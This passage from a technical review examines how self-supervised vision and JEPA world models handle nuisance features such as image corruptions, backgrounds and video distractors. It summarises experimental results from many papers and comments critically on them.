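| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9% to 46.8% | 61.6% to 44.8% | 64.1% to 51.3% | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7% to 60.2% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 69.4% to 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% to 58.7% | 67.2% to 56.4% | 70.1% to 63.8% | 12.4% |

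The average drops are relative to accuracy at severity 1. In percentage points, MAE lost about 16 on average, DINO about 7 and BYOL about 8.

Researchers usually use ImageNet-C to test trained models, but Van Assel and colleagues trained on corrupted images. They gave each image one fixed corruption and loaded the same corrupted version every time. Both views in DINO and BYOL therefore came from one corrupted image, and MAE had to reconstruct corrupted pixels. The experiment thus tests what the networks learn from corrupted data, as the theory requires.

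MAE and DINO used the same vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, while BYOL used a ResNet-50. Each method had its own augmentations. The comparison between MAE and DINO is therefore the closer one, but it still mixes the effect of the objective with that of the augmentations. MAE was already behind at severity 1, so corruption may have widened an existing gap.

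Some of the lost accuracy must be unavoidable, because pixelation and blur destroy detail that no training method can recover. But DINO still reached 60.2% accuracy on the most heavily pixelated images, compared with 46.8% for MAE, so those images evidently still contained much of the information that MAE failed to make readable.

### What the two views share

The conflict probably comes from differences between the nuisances rather than from BYOL and DINO being better methods than SimCLR. BYOL coped fairly well with one kind of nuisance, but when Chen and colleagues ran preliminary tests of it on RandBit, they found that the bits suppressed the image there too.

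Joint-embedding methods are vulnerable to a nuisance feature that survives augmentation in both views and distinguishes one image from another. The random bits meet both conditions perfectly. Even when the Gaussian noise on each photograph is fixed, it meets them poorly, because two random crops usually show different parts of the photograph at different magnifications and their noise patterns rarely line up. Pixelation and zoom blur survive cropping, but they do little to help match views because every image in the dataset has them at the same severity.

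Reconstruction is vulnerable to a nuisance that accounts for much of the pixel variance and spans more directions than the representation has to spare. The similarity between the two views matters less. Gaussian noise at high severity meets both conditions, because it varies independently at every pixel. The bits may account for much of the variance, but they don't span enough directions.

The explanation for MAE is less well supported than the one for joint-embedding. Encoding independent noise would barely help an MAE restore hidden patches. Pixelation and blur remove variation instead of adding it, yet pixelation hurt MAE as much as noise did. The ranking of the methods agrees with the linear theory, but the experiment doesn't show that noise took up much of MAE's representation. Probing the representation for the corruption would have tested this more directly.

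Fog is a better test of the joint-embedding half of the explanation. In ImageNet-C, fog is a random cloudy pattern with large patches, so two crops of one image can easily share it. Van Assel and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images with 16 types of corruption and compared it with a supervised network trained with the same augmentations. Under corruptions such as fog and frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to about 40%, while the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable. Joint-embedding can therefore fail badly on ImageNet-C corruptions too, if they have the wrong structure.

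### Adding the same corruption to the views

If the problem is that the views share the same fog, the linear theory suggests adding more fog to each view independently. Van Assel and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by applying the same corruption again, mildly, at the end of the augmentation.

The gains were large for fog. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1% at severity 4, and the accuracy of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, rose from 43.5% to 70.9% at severity 5. The extra fog was only at severity 1 or 2, so it did not have to match the fog in the data. Extra brightness did not help SimCLR, and neither did extra spatter, which can hide the object.

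Over all 16 corruptions at five severities, the added corruption improved SimCLR's accuracy in 67.5% of cases. Each case included two strengths of added corruption, and if a gain at either strength counted as an improvement, a useless addition would also succeed about two thirds of the time. On four of the corruptions, the corresponding figures were 85% for VICReg and 60% for BYOL. The size of the gains on fog, averaged over five runs, is stronger evidence than any of these percentages.

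### The same object on different backgrounds

Backgrounds resemble fog in that two crops of a photograph often show the same scene. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, therefore changed the backgrounds between views. They first had to separate each object from its surroundings, which they did with a network that finds the most prominent region of an image and needs no human annotation. They then compared three augmentations:

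- Background removal replaces the scene with a plain shade of grey.
- Random backgrounds replace it with the background of another image in the batch.
- Background swaps use random backgrounds and also add a non-matching image whose background is the same as the first view's.

The third design works only for contrastive methods that compare each view with other images. A network that relied on the background would score the added image as a close match and have a high loss. The design therefore penalizes reliance on the background, whereas randomizing the background only makes it uninformative.

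The researchers tested the parts separately on MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that compares each view with a long queue of earlier images. With the standard augmentations, a linear probe reached 67.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Random backgrounds in one view raised this to 68.2% or 68.3%, depending on the view, and random backgrounds in both raised it to 69.1%. The added image brought it to 69.7%. The researchers replaced the background in only 10% of views.

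When Ryali and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey in the first view only, accuracy was 67.8%, practically no gain. It rose to 69.3% when grey backgrounds could also appear in the second view and in the queue. Different objects then often had the same grey background, so the model could no longer use the background to tell them apart.

Later theoretical work describes the same effect. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the example of a bird and a plane against the same sky, where pushing the two images apart makes the network suppress the sky. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates a more general proposition, that every encoder that minimises the contrastive loss suppresses features that are the same across all the matching and non-matching images. Contrastive training therefore preserves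 a background shared only by two views of an image, but suppresses it when different images share it too.

Ryali and colleagues tested background augmentations with MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, which matches views by assigning them to the same clusters. The gains on ordinary photographs were modest but consistent, at 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points in long training runs. Gains reached 4.2 points when only 1% of the ImageNet labels were available for training the probe.

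The effect on ImageNet-9 was larger, at least for MoCo-v2. With background swaps, accuracy on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand) rose from 70.7% to 84.1%, and accuracy on backgrounds from the same class (Mixed-Same) rose from 81.8% to 87.9%. The background gap shrank from 11.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The rise on Mixed-Same suggests some of the improvement came from training on pasted images or from better object recognition, but the smaller gap indicates the model also relied less on backgrounds. BYOL's gap fell from 6.6 to 4.6 points with random backgrounds. SwAV's fell only from 10.9 to 9.3.

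Without background augmentation, longer training widened the gap. BYOL's grew from 6.6 to 9.1 points as training went from 300 to 1,000 passes through the data, and SwAV's also grew slightly. Once the network can reliably match views by their backgrounds, nothing in further training pushes it to stop using them.

Background augmentation did not help every kind of training. With labels, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed between 76.4% and 76.6% at the best settings. This would be expected if the network already learns from the labels that backgrounds vary within a class, although accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about robustness. RotNet, which learns without labels by predicting how far an image has been rotated, did not improve either. Ryali and colleagues suggest that changing backgrounds helps mainly when training involves comparing images.

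### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can now supply backgrounds that were never in the dataset. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used one model to locate the object, another to trace its outline and a third to paint a new scene around it. For Waterbirds, they generated four versions of each training image, one each with an ocean, lake, mountain and forest background.

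They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to match versions of the same bird on different backgrounds. They then trained it on the labels, first with equal weight on each combination of bird and background and then with group DRO.

| Method on Waterbirds | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 70.8% |
| Group DRO alone | 91.6% |
| Generated backgrounds and group DRO, no matching step | 89.6% |
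| Full method | 92.5% |

The matching step raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, which supports the idea that generated backgrounds help more as paired views than as extra labelled images. But group DRO alone achieved nearly all of the full method's 21.7-point gain over ordinary training. The full method beat group DRO by 0.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between group DRO's runs. Retraining the last layer reached 92.3% in the same comparison. Removing the adjusted learning rates for different layers lowered the full method's accuracy to 85.8%, a larger drop than removing the matching step caused.

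The results on MetaShift are more encouraging. Its training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and its test images show both on shelves. The method's accuracy on the worse of the two groups was 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for group DRO and 78.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On photographs of foxes and wolves from a third dataset, NICO++, the method reached 87.4%, almost the same as the 87.3% from retraining the last layer. The researchers kept the test settings, autumn scenes and dim light, out of the generated backgrounds, so this was a fair test of unfamiliar scenery.

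This method only partly avoids using labels. The model that locates the object needs the class name, and group DRO needs a background label for every training image. The people who wrote the Waterbirds prompts also knew that the misleading feature was water or land.

### When nobody has named the nuisance

All these remedies depend on someone knowing the nuisance in advance. Van Assel and colleagues knew which corruption they had added, and Ryali and colleagues had decided that backgrounds were irrelevant. Anyone who knew about RandBit's extra channels could easily make them useless for matching by scrambling them separately in each view. In a medical archive, the equivalent nuisance might be an unnoticed mark left by a particular scanner.

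Identifying which features are nuisances also requires knowing the later task. A representation that ignores backgrounds is useful for naming birds but less useful for identifying their habitat. Labels define what is irrelevant to one task, whereas the choice of augmentation determines what is ignored in every task that uses the representation.

Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less prior knowledge. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes several attempts to remove suppression by changing the loss or the choice of non-matching images. One alters features inside the network during training, and another compares each image mainly with others from its own cluster, which share its easiest features.

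Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace SimCLR's loss with

loss = −log tr( (W + λI)^(−1) B ),

where W measures how much the representations of two views of one image differ, B measures how much the images differ from one another, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They also give a formal definition of feature suppression. A representation suppresses a chosen feature if no linear function of the representation can reproduce that feature exactly. This is stricter than the usual meaning, since a feature can be slightly distorted and still be easy to use.

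In the simulation, two coordinates determine the class and 16 contain independent noise. A classifier based on nearby examples reached 58.0% accuracy on SimCLR's representation, close to guessing, and 85.3% on the new method's. Both figures come from a single run. SimCLR's failure is surprising because the two informative coordinates have more variance than all 16 noise coordinates together, and the augmentation disturbs them less relative to their size. Under the linear theory, they would rank first. The 16 noise coordinates may jointly have done more to identify each example than the two informative ones, or this SimCLR network may have trained badly.

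Wu and colleagues also tested the method on blood-cell images from 24 patients. It classified 18 correctly and SimCLR classified 16, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the method is better. Random bits would probably remain a problem because the new loss still depends on the augmentation. A nuisance that is identical in both views adds nothing to W and a lot to B, so the loss rewards it as much as a perfect signal.

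Another approach is to change the order of the training data. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on images with added noise. Under mild noise, longer training and more data recovered much of the lost accuracy but never all of it. The researchers then trained a denoising network on the noisy images alone, trained DINOv2 on the denoised images, and finished training it on the noisy originals. With an added loss term that kept the representations close to those of the denoised images, this raised probe accuracy on ImageNet by 4.8% under extreme noise.

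A small MNIST experiment by Lu and colleagues shows why the training order can matter. A simple joint-embedding network reached 91.2% accuracy when trained and tested on clean digits, but 64.6% when trained and tested on noisy ones. When they trained it on clean digits first and noisy ones afterwards, it reached 83.1% on the noisy test images. The noisy digits therefore still contained much of the information that the network trained only on them had failed to extract. This method needs less knowledge of the noise than adding matched noise to the views, but the denoiser still has to suit the kind of noise, since one designed for random specks would not remove a forest behind a bird.

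*Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to mask the parts of an image whose removal changes the representation most, while the main network learns to keep the representation the same. The masks tend to cover whole objects or regions, and nobody has to specify in advance which ones are irrelevant. With a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet images, this raised BYOL's probe accuracy from 56.3% to 61.4% but SimCLR's only from 55.1% to 55.9%. On full-sized images, a version that needs less compute and applies one mask at a time helped BYOL and slightly hurt SimCLR. Shi and colleagues also report better results on the ImageNet-9 backgrounds. However, the masking network has no information about which region is the signal, so it can mask the bird in a photo as readily as the forest behind it.

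## Experiments with video and control: distracting backgrounds over time

Consecutive video frames can serve as the two views, which removes the need to design an augmentation. Whether the views share a nuisance feature then depends on how it changes over time. A background may stay fixed throughout a sequence, drift slowly, or change completely at every frame. A model that predicts the next frame's representation gains nothing from encoding a background that changes completely, but a fixed background is the easiest part of the video to predict.

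The difference matters most for world models, which predict how a scene will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. A robot can plan with such a model by comparing the predicted results of different actions with a goal. Many recent world models are JEPAs, which predict representations without reconstructing pixels.

Distraction benchmarks for control are older than these models. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) extended the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks that the best algorithms could by then solve as efficiently from images as from the exact state of the simulation. The paper described the original as a poor proxy for real robots, so it added visual distractions at several levels of difficulty. It then compared reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards, whereas most of the newer experiments train without them.

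### A moving dot on fixed and changing backgrounds

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, generated a million 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square. A known action gives the dot's displacement at every step. They placed either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph behind the dot. In one condition they redrew the background at every frame, and in the other they changed it only between videos.

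The experiments compared two JEPAs, one with VICReg's penalties and one with SimCLR's contrastive loss, against a model that reconstructed the frames. Each model encoded the first frame and then predicted the later representations from the actions. A linear probe estimated the dot's position from those predictions.

All the methods located the dot well when the background changed at every frame. When the background stayed fixed, both JEPAs failed, even though the researchers had tuned them separately for each type and strength of background. Reconstruction kept working on fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times the dot's brightness. But with settings chosen for clean videos, it did badly on changing random pixels, which the JEPAs handled without retuning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, also found that predicting representations was more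 robust when observations were unpredictable.

A JEPA can reach its minimum loss without representing the dot at all. The encoder can copy background pixels into the representation, and the predictor can repeat them unchanged. If the background is fixed within each video, the prediction error is zero. The penalties against collapse are also zero, because the pixels are independent and differ between videos.

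As *H-JEPA* (2026) points out, this argument shows that the loss permits such an encoder, but not that training produces one. The dot is also predictable, because the actions determine where it goes, so an encoder that kept both the dot and the background could also reach a loss near zero. Sobal and colleagues provide evidence that training does drop the dot, using another dataset with three dots in separate colour channels. One dot follows the actions, one moves unpredictably and one stays still. The table gives the probe's error in locating each dot within a square with sides of length 1.

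| Method | Dot that follows the actions | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs represented the stationary dot and little else. Lack of space can hardly explain this, since a dot's position takes two numbers and the representation has 512. With VICReg, the dot that followed the actions was even harder to locate than in an untrained network. Inverse dynamics, which trains the model to predict the action from two consecutive representations, kept the dot that the actions controlled but lost the stationary one, which would be a problem if the stationary dot marked a goal.

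Backgrounds in real videos usually lie between the two extremes. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dashcam videos might learn the clouds instead of the traffic. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure with noise that changed at different speeds. Motion alone does not make a nuisance easy to discard. The theory in *H-JEPA* separates unpredictable distractors from the background, but it treats objects that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan, like a fixed background.

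### Predictive closure: features chosen as a set

These explanations are based on how well each feature's present predicts its own future. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that this leaves out what features reveal about one another. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random, so its next colour is unpredictable, but its current colour predicts whether a cyclist will ride or stop. A model that represents the cyclist may therefore do better if it also represents the light.

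Let S be a set of features and Y_t(S) their values at time t. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained JEPA represents

S* = the feasible set S with the largest I( Y_t(S) ; Y_{t+1}(S) ),

where I is mutual information. In words, the model favours the set whose present values reveal most about the same set's next values. They call this set the predictive closure. A set is feasible if the representation can hold it and if its values carry exactly the amount of information that the penalty against collapse prescribes. The proof assumes Gaussian prediction errors of equal size in every direction. Without that assumption, training maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

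For example, suppose the representation has room for exactly two binary features, and each feature is on and off equally often. The light is random at every step, and the cyclist rides at the next step exactly when the light is green now. Each of two clouds has an 85% chance of staying the same from one step to the next, and two marks on a wall never change within a video.

| Pair in the representation | Information about the pair's own next values |
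|---|---|
| Light and one cloud | 0.39 bits |
| Two clouds | 0.78 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 1.00 bit |
| Two marks on the wall | 2.00 bits |

The light and the cyclist each score zero on their own, because the cyclist's next move depends on the light and not on what the cyclist is doing now. As a pair, they score higher than the clouds but lower than the marks on the wall, so the theory is consistent with what Sobal and colleagues report about fixed backgrounds.

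Levy and colleagues also write the same objective as a sum to be made as small as possible:

H( Y_{t+1}(S) | X_t ) + I( X_t ; Y_{t+1}(S) | Y_t(S) ),

where X_t is the whole current frame and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left-hand term is the uncertainty about the set's future that would remain even with the whole frame known. The right-hand term, called predictive leakage, is what the discarded parts of the frame could have added to the prediction. The light and cyclist have an uncertainty of 1 bit and no leakage. If a cloud replaces the light, the uncertainty falls to 0.61 bits, but the leakage rises to 1 bit because the model no longer has the light to predict the cyclist.

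To test the theory, the researchers trained JEPAs on collages of CIFAR-10 photographs. The representation had only three numbers, so the features had to compete for space. One collage contained two photographs and a small light, and one of the photographs changed at each step. With probability q, the light determined which photograph changed; otherwise the choice was random. The light therefore indicated the right photograph 50% of the time at q = 0, 75% at q = 0.5 and 100% at q = 1. The light's next colour was always random. As q rose, a probe could read the light from the representation more accurately, although stronger regularisation weakened this effect.

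Another experiment used two pairs of photographs, A with B and C with D, in which a photograph could be copied to its partner's position in the next frame. The average probability of copying was 80% for A and B. The researchers raised the average for C and D from 75% to 95% by changing a single link. After this change, C and D replaced A and B as the better-represented pair in all three training runs, although nothing about A and B had changed.

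High predictability did not help a group that was too large to fit. A and B, now with an average copying probability of 85%, competed with a group whose average was 93%. The more predictable group was better represented when it had two photographs. When it had 16, A and B were better represented in all three runs, but in only one of three with weaker regularisation.

These relationships also make it possible to influence a feature indirectly. Adding a loss for reconstructing C made D easier to read, although the model never had to reconstruct D. Giving C directly to the predictor also strengthened D in most settings. It also strengthened A and weakened B, which the theory doesn't explain. The experiments test the direction of each effect in very small representations, and the size of these effects in large models trained on natural video is unknown.

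### The "noisy TV" that a JEPA ignored

One experiment seems to contradict the finding that JEPAs keep predictable nuisances. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, describes a strong and predictable distractor that JEPAs filtered out. The name "noisy TV" comes from a thought experiment about a curious agent that cannot stop watching unpredictable static. Huang's distractor is different, because it changes gradually. Each observation has 20 numbers:

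x_t = C s_t + σ D d_t + a little noise.

The signal s is a vector of four numbers that rotates at each step, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. At each step, the distractor d is 90% of its previous value plus fresh noise. C and D are fixed matrices, and σ sets the distractor's strength without affecting how predictable it is.

Huang compared a standard JEPA with two probabilistic versions, VJEPA and BJEPA, and with two models that produce observations. One is a VAE that reconstructs the current observation, and the other predicts the next one. All five models are linear and have a four-dimensional representation. The table shows how much of the variance in the signal and in the distractor a linear probe recovered on test data at σ = 8, the highest setting.

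| Model | Signal recovered (R²) | Distractor recovered (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Prediction of the next observation | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| JEPA | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| VJEPA | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| BJEPA | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The distractor is weaker than Huang's description suggests. Huang describes its variance as up to about 64 times the signal's, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels corresponds to only about 1.7 times. The JEPA's training and test scores at σ = 8 are also identical to its scores with no distractor, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

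The result fits the earlier findings if we account for how predictable the signal is. In the linear theory of Van Assel and colleagues, joint-embedding ranks directions by the correlation between two views, which here are consecutive steps. If each signal coordinate has a variance of about 1, the signal's correlation is about 0.995 after allowing for the rotation. The distractor's correlation is at most 0.9, however large σ becomes. The four signal dimensions therefore rank first and fill all four dimensions of the representation.

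The representation thus encoded the signal instead of the distractor because the signal was more predictable and there was no room for both. Sobal and colleagues' fixed backgrounds were perfectly predictable and had hundreds of independent pixels. Huang writes that VJEPA will ignore noise "regardless of its magnitude", which is reasonable but doesn't cover persistence. The linear theory predicts that a distractor that kept 99.9% of its value at each step would displace the signal. A larger representation could also have room for the distractor. Varying the distractor's persistence and the representation's size would be a much stronger test than raising σ.

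### When the unpredictable feature is the signal

A preference for predictable features can also make a model discard information it needs. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses small greyscale images in which a corner patch shows one of two values. The patch determines which action earns a reward, but its value is random at every step and the agent cannot influence it. The background is a fully predictable pattern of moving waves.

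A linear probe on a JEPA's representation identified the patch 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the predictor the agent's actions, or adding inverse dynamics with random actions, raised this only to 52%. A reconstruction model reached 100%, but it also kept patches that were irrelevant to the reward. A JEPA that also learned from rewards reached 100% on this patch and dropped the irrelevant ones.

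Reward labels on only 2% of the steps gave a probe accuracy of 77%, and labels on 5% gave 100%. Enlarging the plain JEPA's representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers helped much less, raising accuracy only from 51% to 56%. In a second environment, Pendharkar varied how often the patch changed without changing its importance for the reward. The JEPA's accuracy was 61% when the patch was random and 100% when it was constant.

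Unpredictability may be only part of the explanation. Pendharkar expected every method to keep a relevant patch that the agent controls, but the JEPA with access to the actions scored 51% on that patch too, even though the action made its next value predictable. The patch covers only 9 of 144 pixels, and the model may have encoded the rich, predictable background instead.

Predictive closure explains why the representation lost the random patch, because the patch predicts nothing else in the images. The reward is not visible and the actions were random, so keeping the patch would not have improved any prediction. A real traffic light affects how the traffic around it moves, so a JEPA is more likely to represent it. It is unknown how often useful cues are as isolated as Pendharkar's, and Pendharkar makes no claim about large pretrained models.

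### Planning with a distracting background

Three recent papers add nuisances to the same four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, reaching a target with an arm, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot. All three use the same baseline, LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA world model trained from pixels and actions. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, predicts the outcomes of hundreds of candidate action sequences, and chooses the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal in the representation. If the representation does not encode the arm, this distance cannot show whether the arm is getting nearer to the goal.

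| Nuisance | When the model meets it | LeWM's average success | Proposed method's average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | – |
| Wood texture, fixed within each attempt | Training and testing | 20% | 82% (MotionJEPA) |
| Two rectangles moving at constant speed | Training and testing | 21% | 79% (CF-JEPA) |
| Patch of random noise | Testing only | 67% | 86% (Flow-JEPA) |

The wood texture comes from Karmann and colleagues, who replaced each task's background with a random crop of one picture. LeWM succeeded at pushing the block 4% of the time, compared with 96% on the original images. Their own method, MotionJEPA, subtracts each frame from the next and encodes the difference, which removes anything that stayed still. The model must predict this encoded difference from the representations of the two frames, so those representations have to include information about whatever moved.

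MotionJEPA's extra objective needs no action labels. Inverse dynamics, which does need them, averaged 77% on the same tasks, and combining the two reached 86%. All the methods did worse over a longer planning horizon. LeWM averaged 12%, inverse dynamics 59% and MotionJEPA 70%.

Karmann and colleagues also used non-linear probes to test what the models represented in a simple version of Pong. With its default settings, LeWM encoded the slowly changing score almost perfectly, but the probes could recover essentially nothing about the ball or the bats. They could recover both from an untrained network, so training had removed this information. The representation had 192 numbers, while the game state had only six. The problem did not show up in the training loss. Tuning recovered most of the lost information in Pong but not in two more complicated games, whereas MotionJEPA kept every feature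 in all three.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) placed moving rectangles at the edges of the image, where they never covered the task. The rectangles moved at constant speed, so they were predictable. They harmed LeWM as much as the still texture did. CF-JEPA divides the representation into a controllable part, which the actions affect, and a part they do not affect, and the planner uses only the controllable part. Inverse dynamics pushes information about the actions into the controllable part, and an opposing loss penalises that information in the other part.

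For the arm task, Byrd and colleagues measured how many directions the representation's variance was effectively spread over. The rectangles reduced this number from 48 to 2 for LeWM and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA. The measure does not identify what the remaining directions encode, but a decoder trained on LeWM's representations could not reproduce the arm. LeWM's representations had therefore lost information needed for the task, so the nuisance did more than take up variance.

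CF-JEPA resisted distractors but did worse than LeWM without them, succeeding at reaching in 61% of attempts and at pushing in 78%, compared with LeWM's 86% and 96%. Its advantage over inverse dynamics alone was large for reaching (48% against 10%), but on the other three tasks the two were within three percentage points until the researchers added many more rectangles. Moving the cube, one of those three tasks, hardly tests perception. Its success rate stayed the same even when the camera no longer showed the robot, because the controller needs only the goal's representation.

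A distracted model can also fail while its representation still holds the necessary information. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) added up to 30 flickering cells, none of them affected by the agent, to a small grid world. The average distance between the model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, so a planner could barely tell the actions apart. A probe could still recover the action's effect from the representation, and the validation loss kept improving. In the Atari game Freeway, the model with the lowest validation loss had this fault in 17 of 36 runs.

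The remedy is to average the predictions over all possible actions and subtract that average from each prediction. This exactly cancels whatever the distractors contribute equally to every prediction and leaves the differences between actions. The method works on models that are already trained. It fails if a distractor's motion depends on the agent's actions, as the motion of the agent's shadow does.

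The noise patch instead tests how LeWM handles noise that appears only during planning, after training on clean images. In *Flow-JEPA*, Huo, Song and Luo (2026) centred the patch on a part of the background away from the agent and the relevant objects. LeWM's average success rate fell from 86% to 67%, while Flow-JEPA's fell from 92% to 86%. LeWM predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so an early error can grow. Flow-JEPA starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a whole sequence of future representations.

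The block-pushing task gives the best clue to which part of LeWM is vulnerable to noise. For this task, Flow-JEPA combined a new predictor with a frozen encoder from a model trained with LeWM's step-by-step method. It succeeded in 90% of the noisy attempts, compared with 58% for LeWM. The encoder trained with the older method was therefore good enough, and much of LeWM's loss on this task probably came from how its predictor handled slightly disturbed representations. Because Flow-JEPA both predicts the whole sequence at once and trains with random noise, the comparison does not show which change accounts for its advantage.

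## Tests on finished image models: swapped and removed backgrounds

The planner that was shown a patch of noise only at test time had been trained on clean images. Most background tests on photographs work the same way. Researchers take a trained model, change the background around an object and check whether the model's output changes. This measures how much the model relies on the background, but it doesn't show what the same network would have learned if the backgrounds had been scrambled during training.

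### ImageNet-9 and its control

Xiao and colleagues chose nine classes for ImageNet-9, with 450 test images each: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. For two of the variants, they covered the rectangle that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object. For the others, they traced the object's outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

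| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Kept | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with repeated background | Kept | 43.6% |
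| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Kept | 34.0% |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so the network could often identify the class with no object in the picture. It did best when the hole had the object's outline, which means removing an object can leave its shape behind. For Only-BG-T, the researchers filled the hole with a repeated strip of the scene. They didn't use a neural network to generate the missing pixels because it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and put an insect back.

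The scores of a ResNet-50 pretrained on the whole of ImageNet show why the BG-gap starts from Mixed-Same and not from Original. They are 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. From Original to Mixed-Rand the network loses 19.9 points, but 13.9 of those are already gone when the new background comes from the right class. Rough edges, bad outlines and traces of the old scene could all contribute to that loss. The BG-gap counts only the rest:

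BG-gap = 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points.

About one in nine Mixed-Rand images should have a background from the object's own class, because if none did, the background would rule out a class. The difference in accuracy between right-class and wrong-class backgrounds is therefore slightly larger than the gap, at about 6.8 points.

The five networks pretrained on ImageNet had gaps of 6.0 to 13.6 points, while five that Xiao and colleagues trained only on the nine classes had gaps of 12.6 to 22.0. ResNet-50's gap was 6.0 points with ImageNet pretraining and 14.3 when trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could explain only part of the difference. Splitting the same photographs into 144 narrower classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and adding more photographs hardly changed it.

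### Two figures that are easy to misread

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. Because they tried many backgrounds per object, this figure is weak evidence about the effect of a typical one. If each of 2,000 backgrounds had an independent 0.1% chance of misleading the classifier about a given object, at least one would succeed for about 86% of objects. Real backgrounds vary far more in how often they mislead the classifier, and the most effective insect background misled a ResNet-50 on 52% of the objects that were not insects.

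The other figure, 35%, is the share of images that "require" their background, meaning the network classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. The network had trained on the small Original set, with 5,045 images per class.

That probably overstates how much the network depends on the background. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% on Original to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so some of the failures come from the pasting. The count also includes objects the network might have recognised on plain grey but not in front of a misleading scene.

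### Training on random backgrounds

Training on random backgrounds might fix the problem they expose. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each variant and tested it on all the other variants.

| Training images | Accuracy on Original | Accuracy on Mixed-Same | Accuracy on Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
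| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

Training on Mixed-Rand closed the gap. Accuracy rose by about 18 points on Mixed-Rand and by 22 on Mixed-Next, where the background always indicates a wrong class. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 12.7 points.

Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from training only on cut-and-paste images. The network trained on Mixed-Same (the middle row) had informative backgrounds throughout and still lost 10.9 points on Original. Losing the background's information accounts for perhaps 2 points.

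If so, mixing in ordinary photographs should help. *ForAug* (2025) found this mixing crucial for a later method that recombines objects and backgrounds. Ryali and colleagues replaced only 10% of backgrounds when training without labels, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly.

The loss of accuracy also disappears when the test images are themselves composites. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the original training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% after ordinary training and 92.2% after training on swapped backgrounds.

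### More accurate models read more and are misled less

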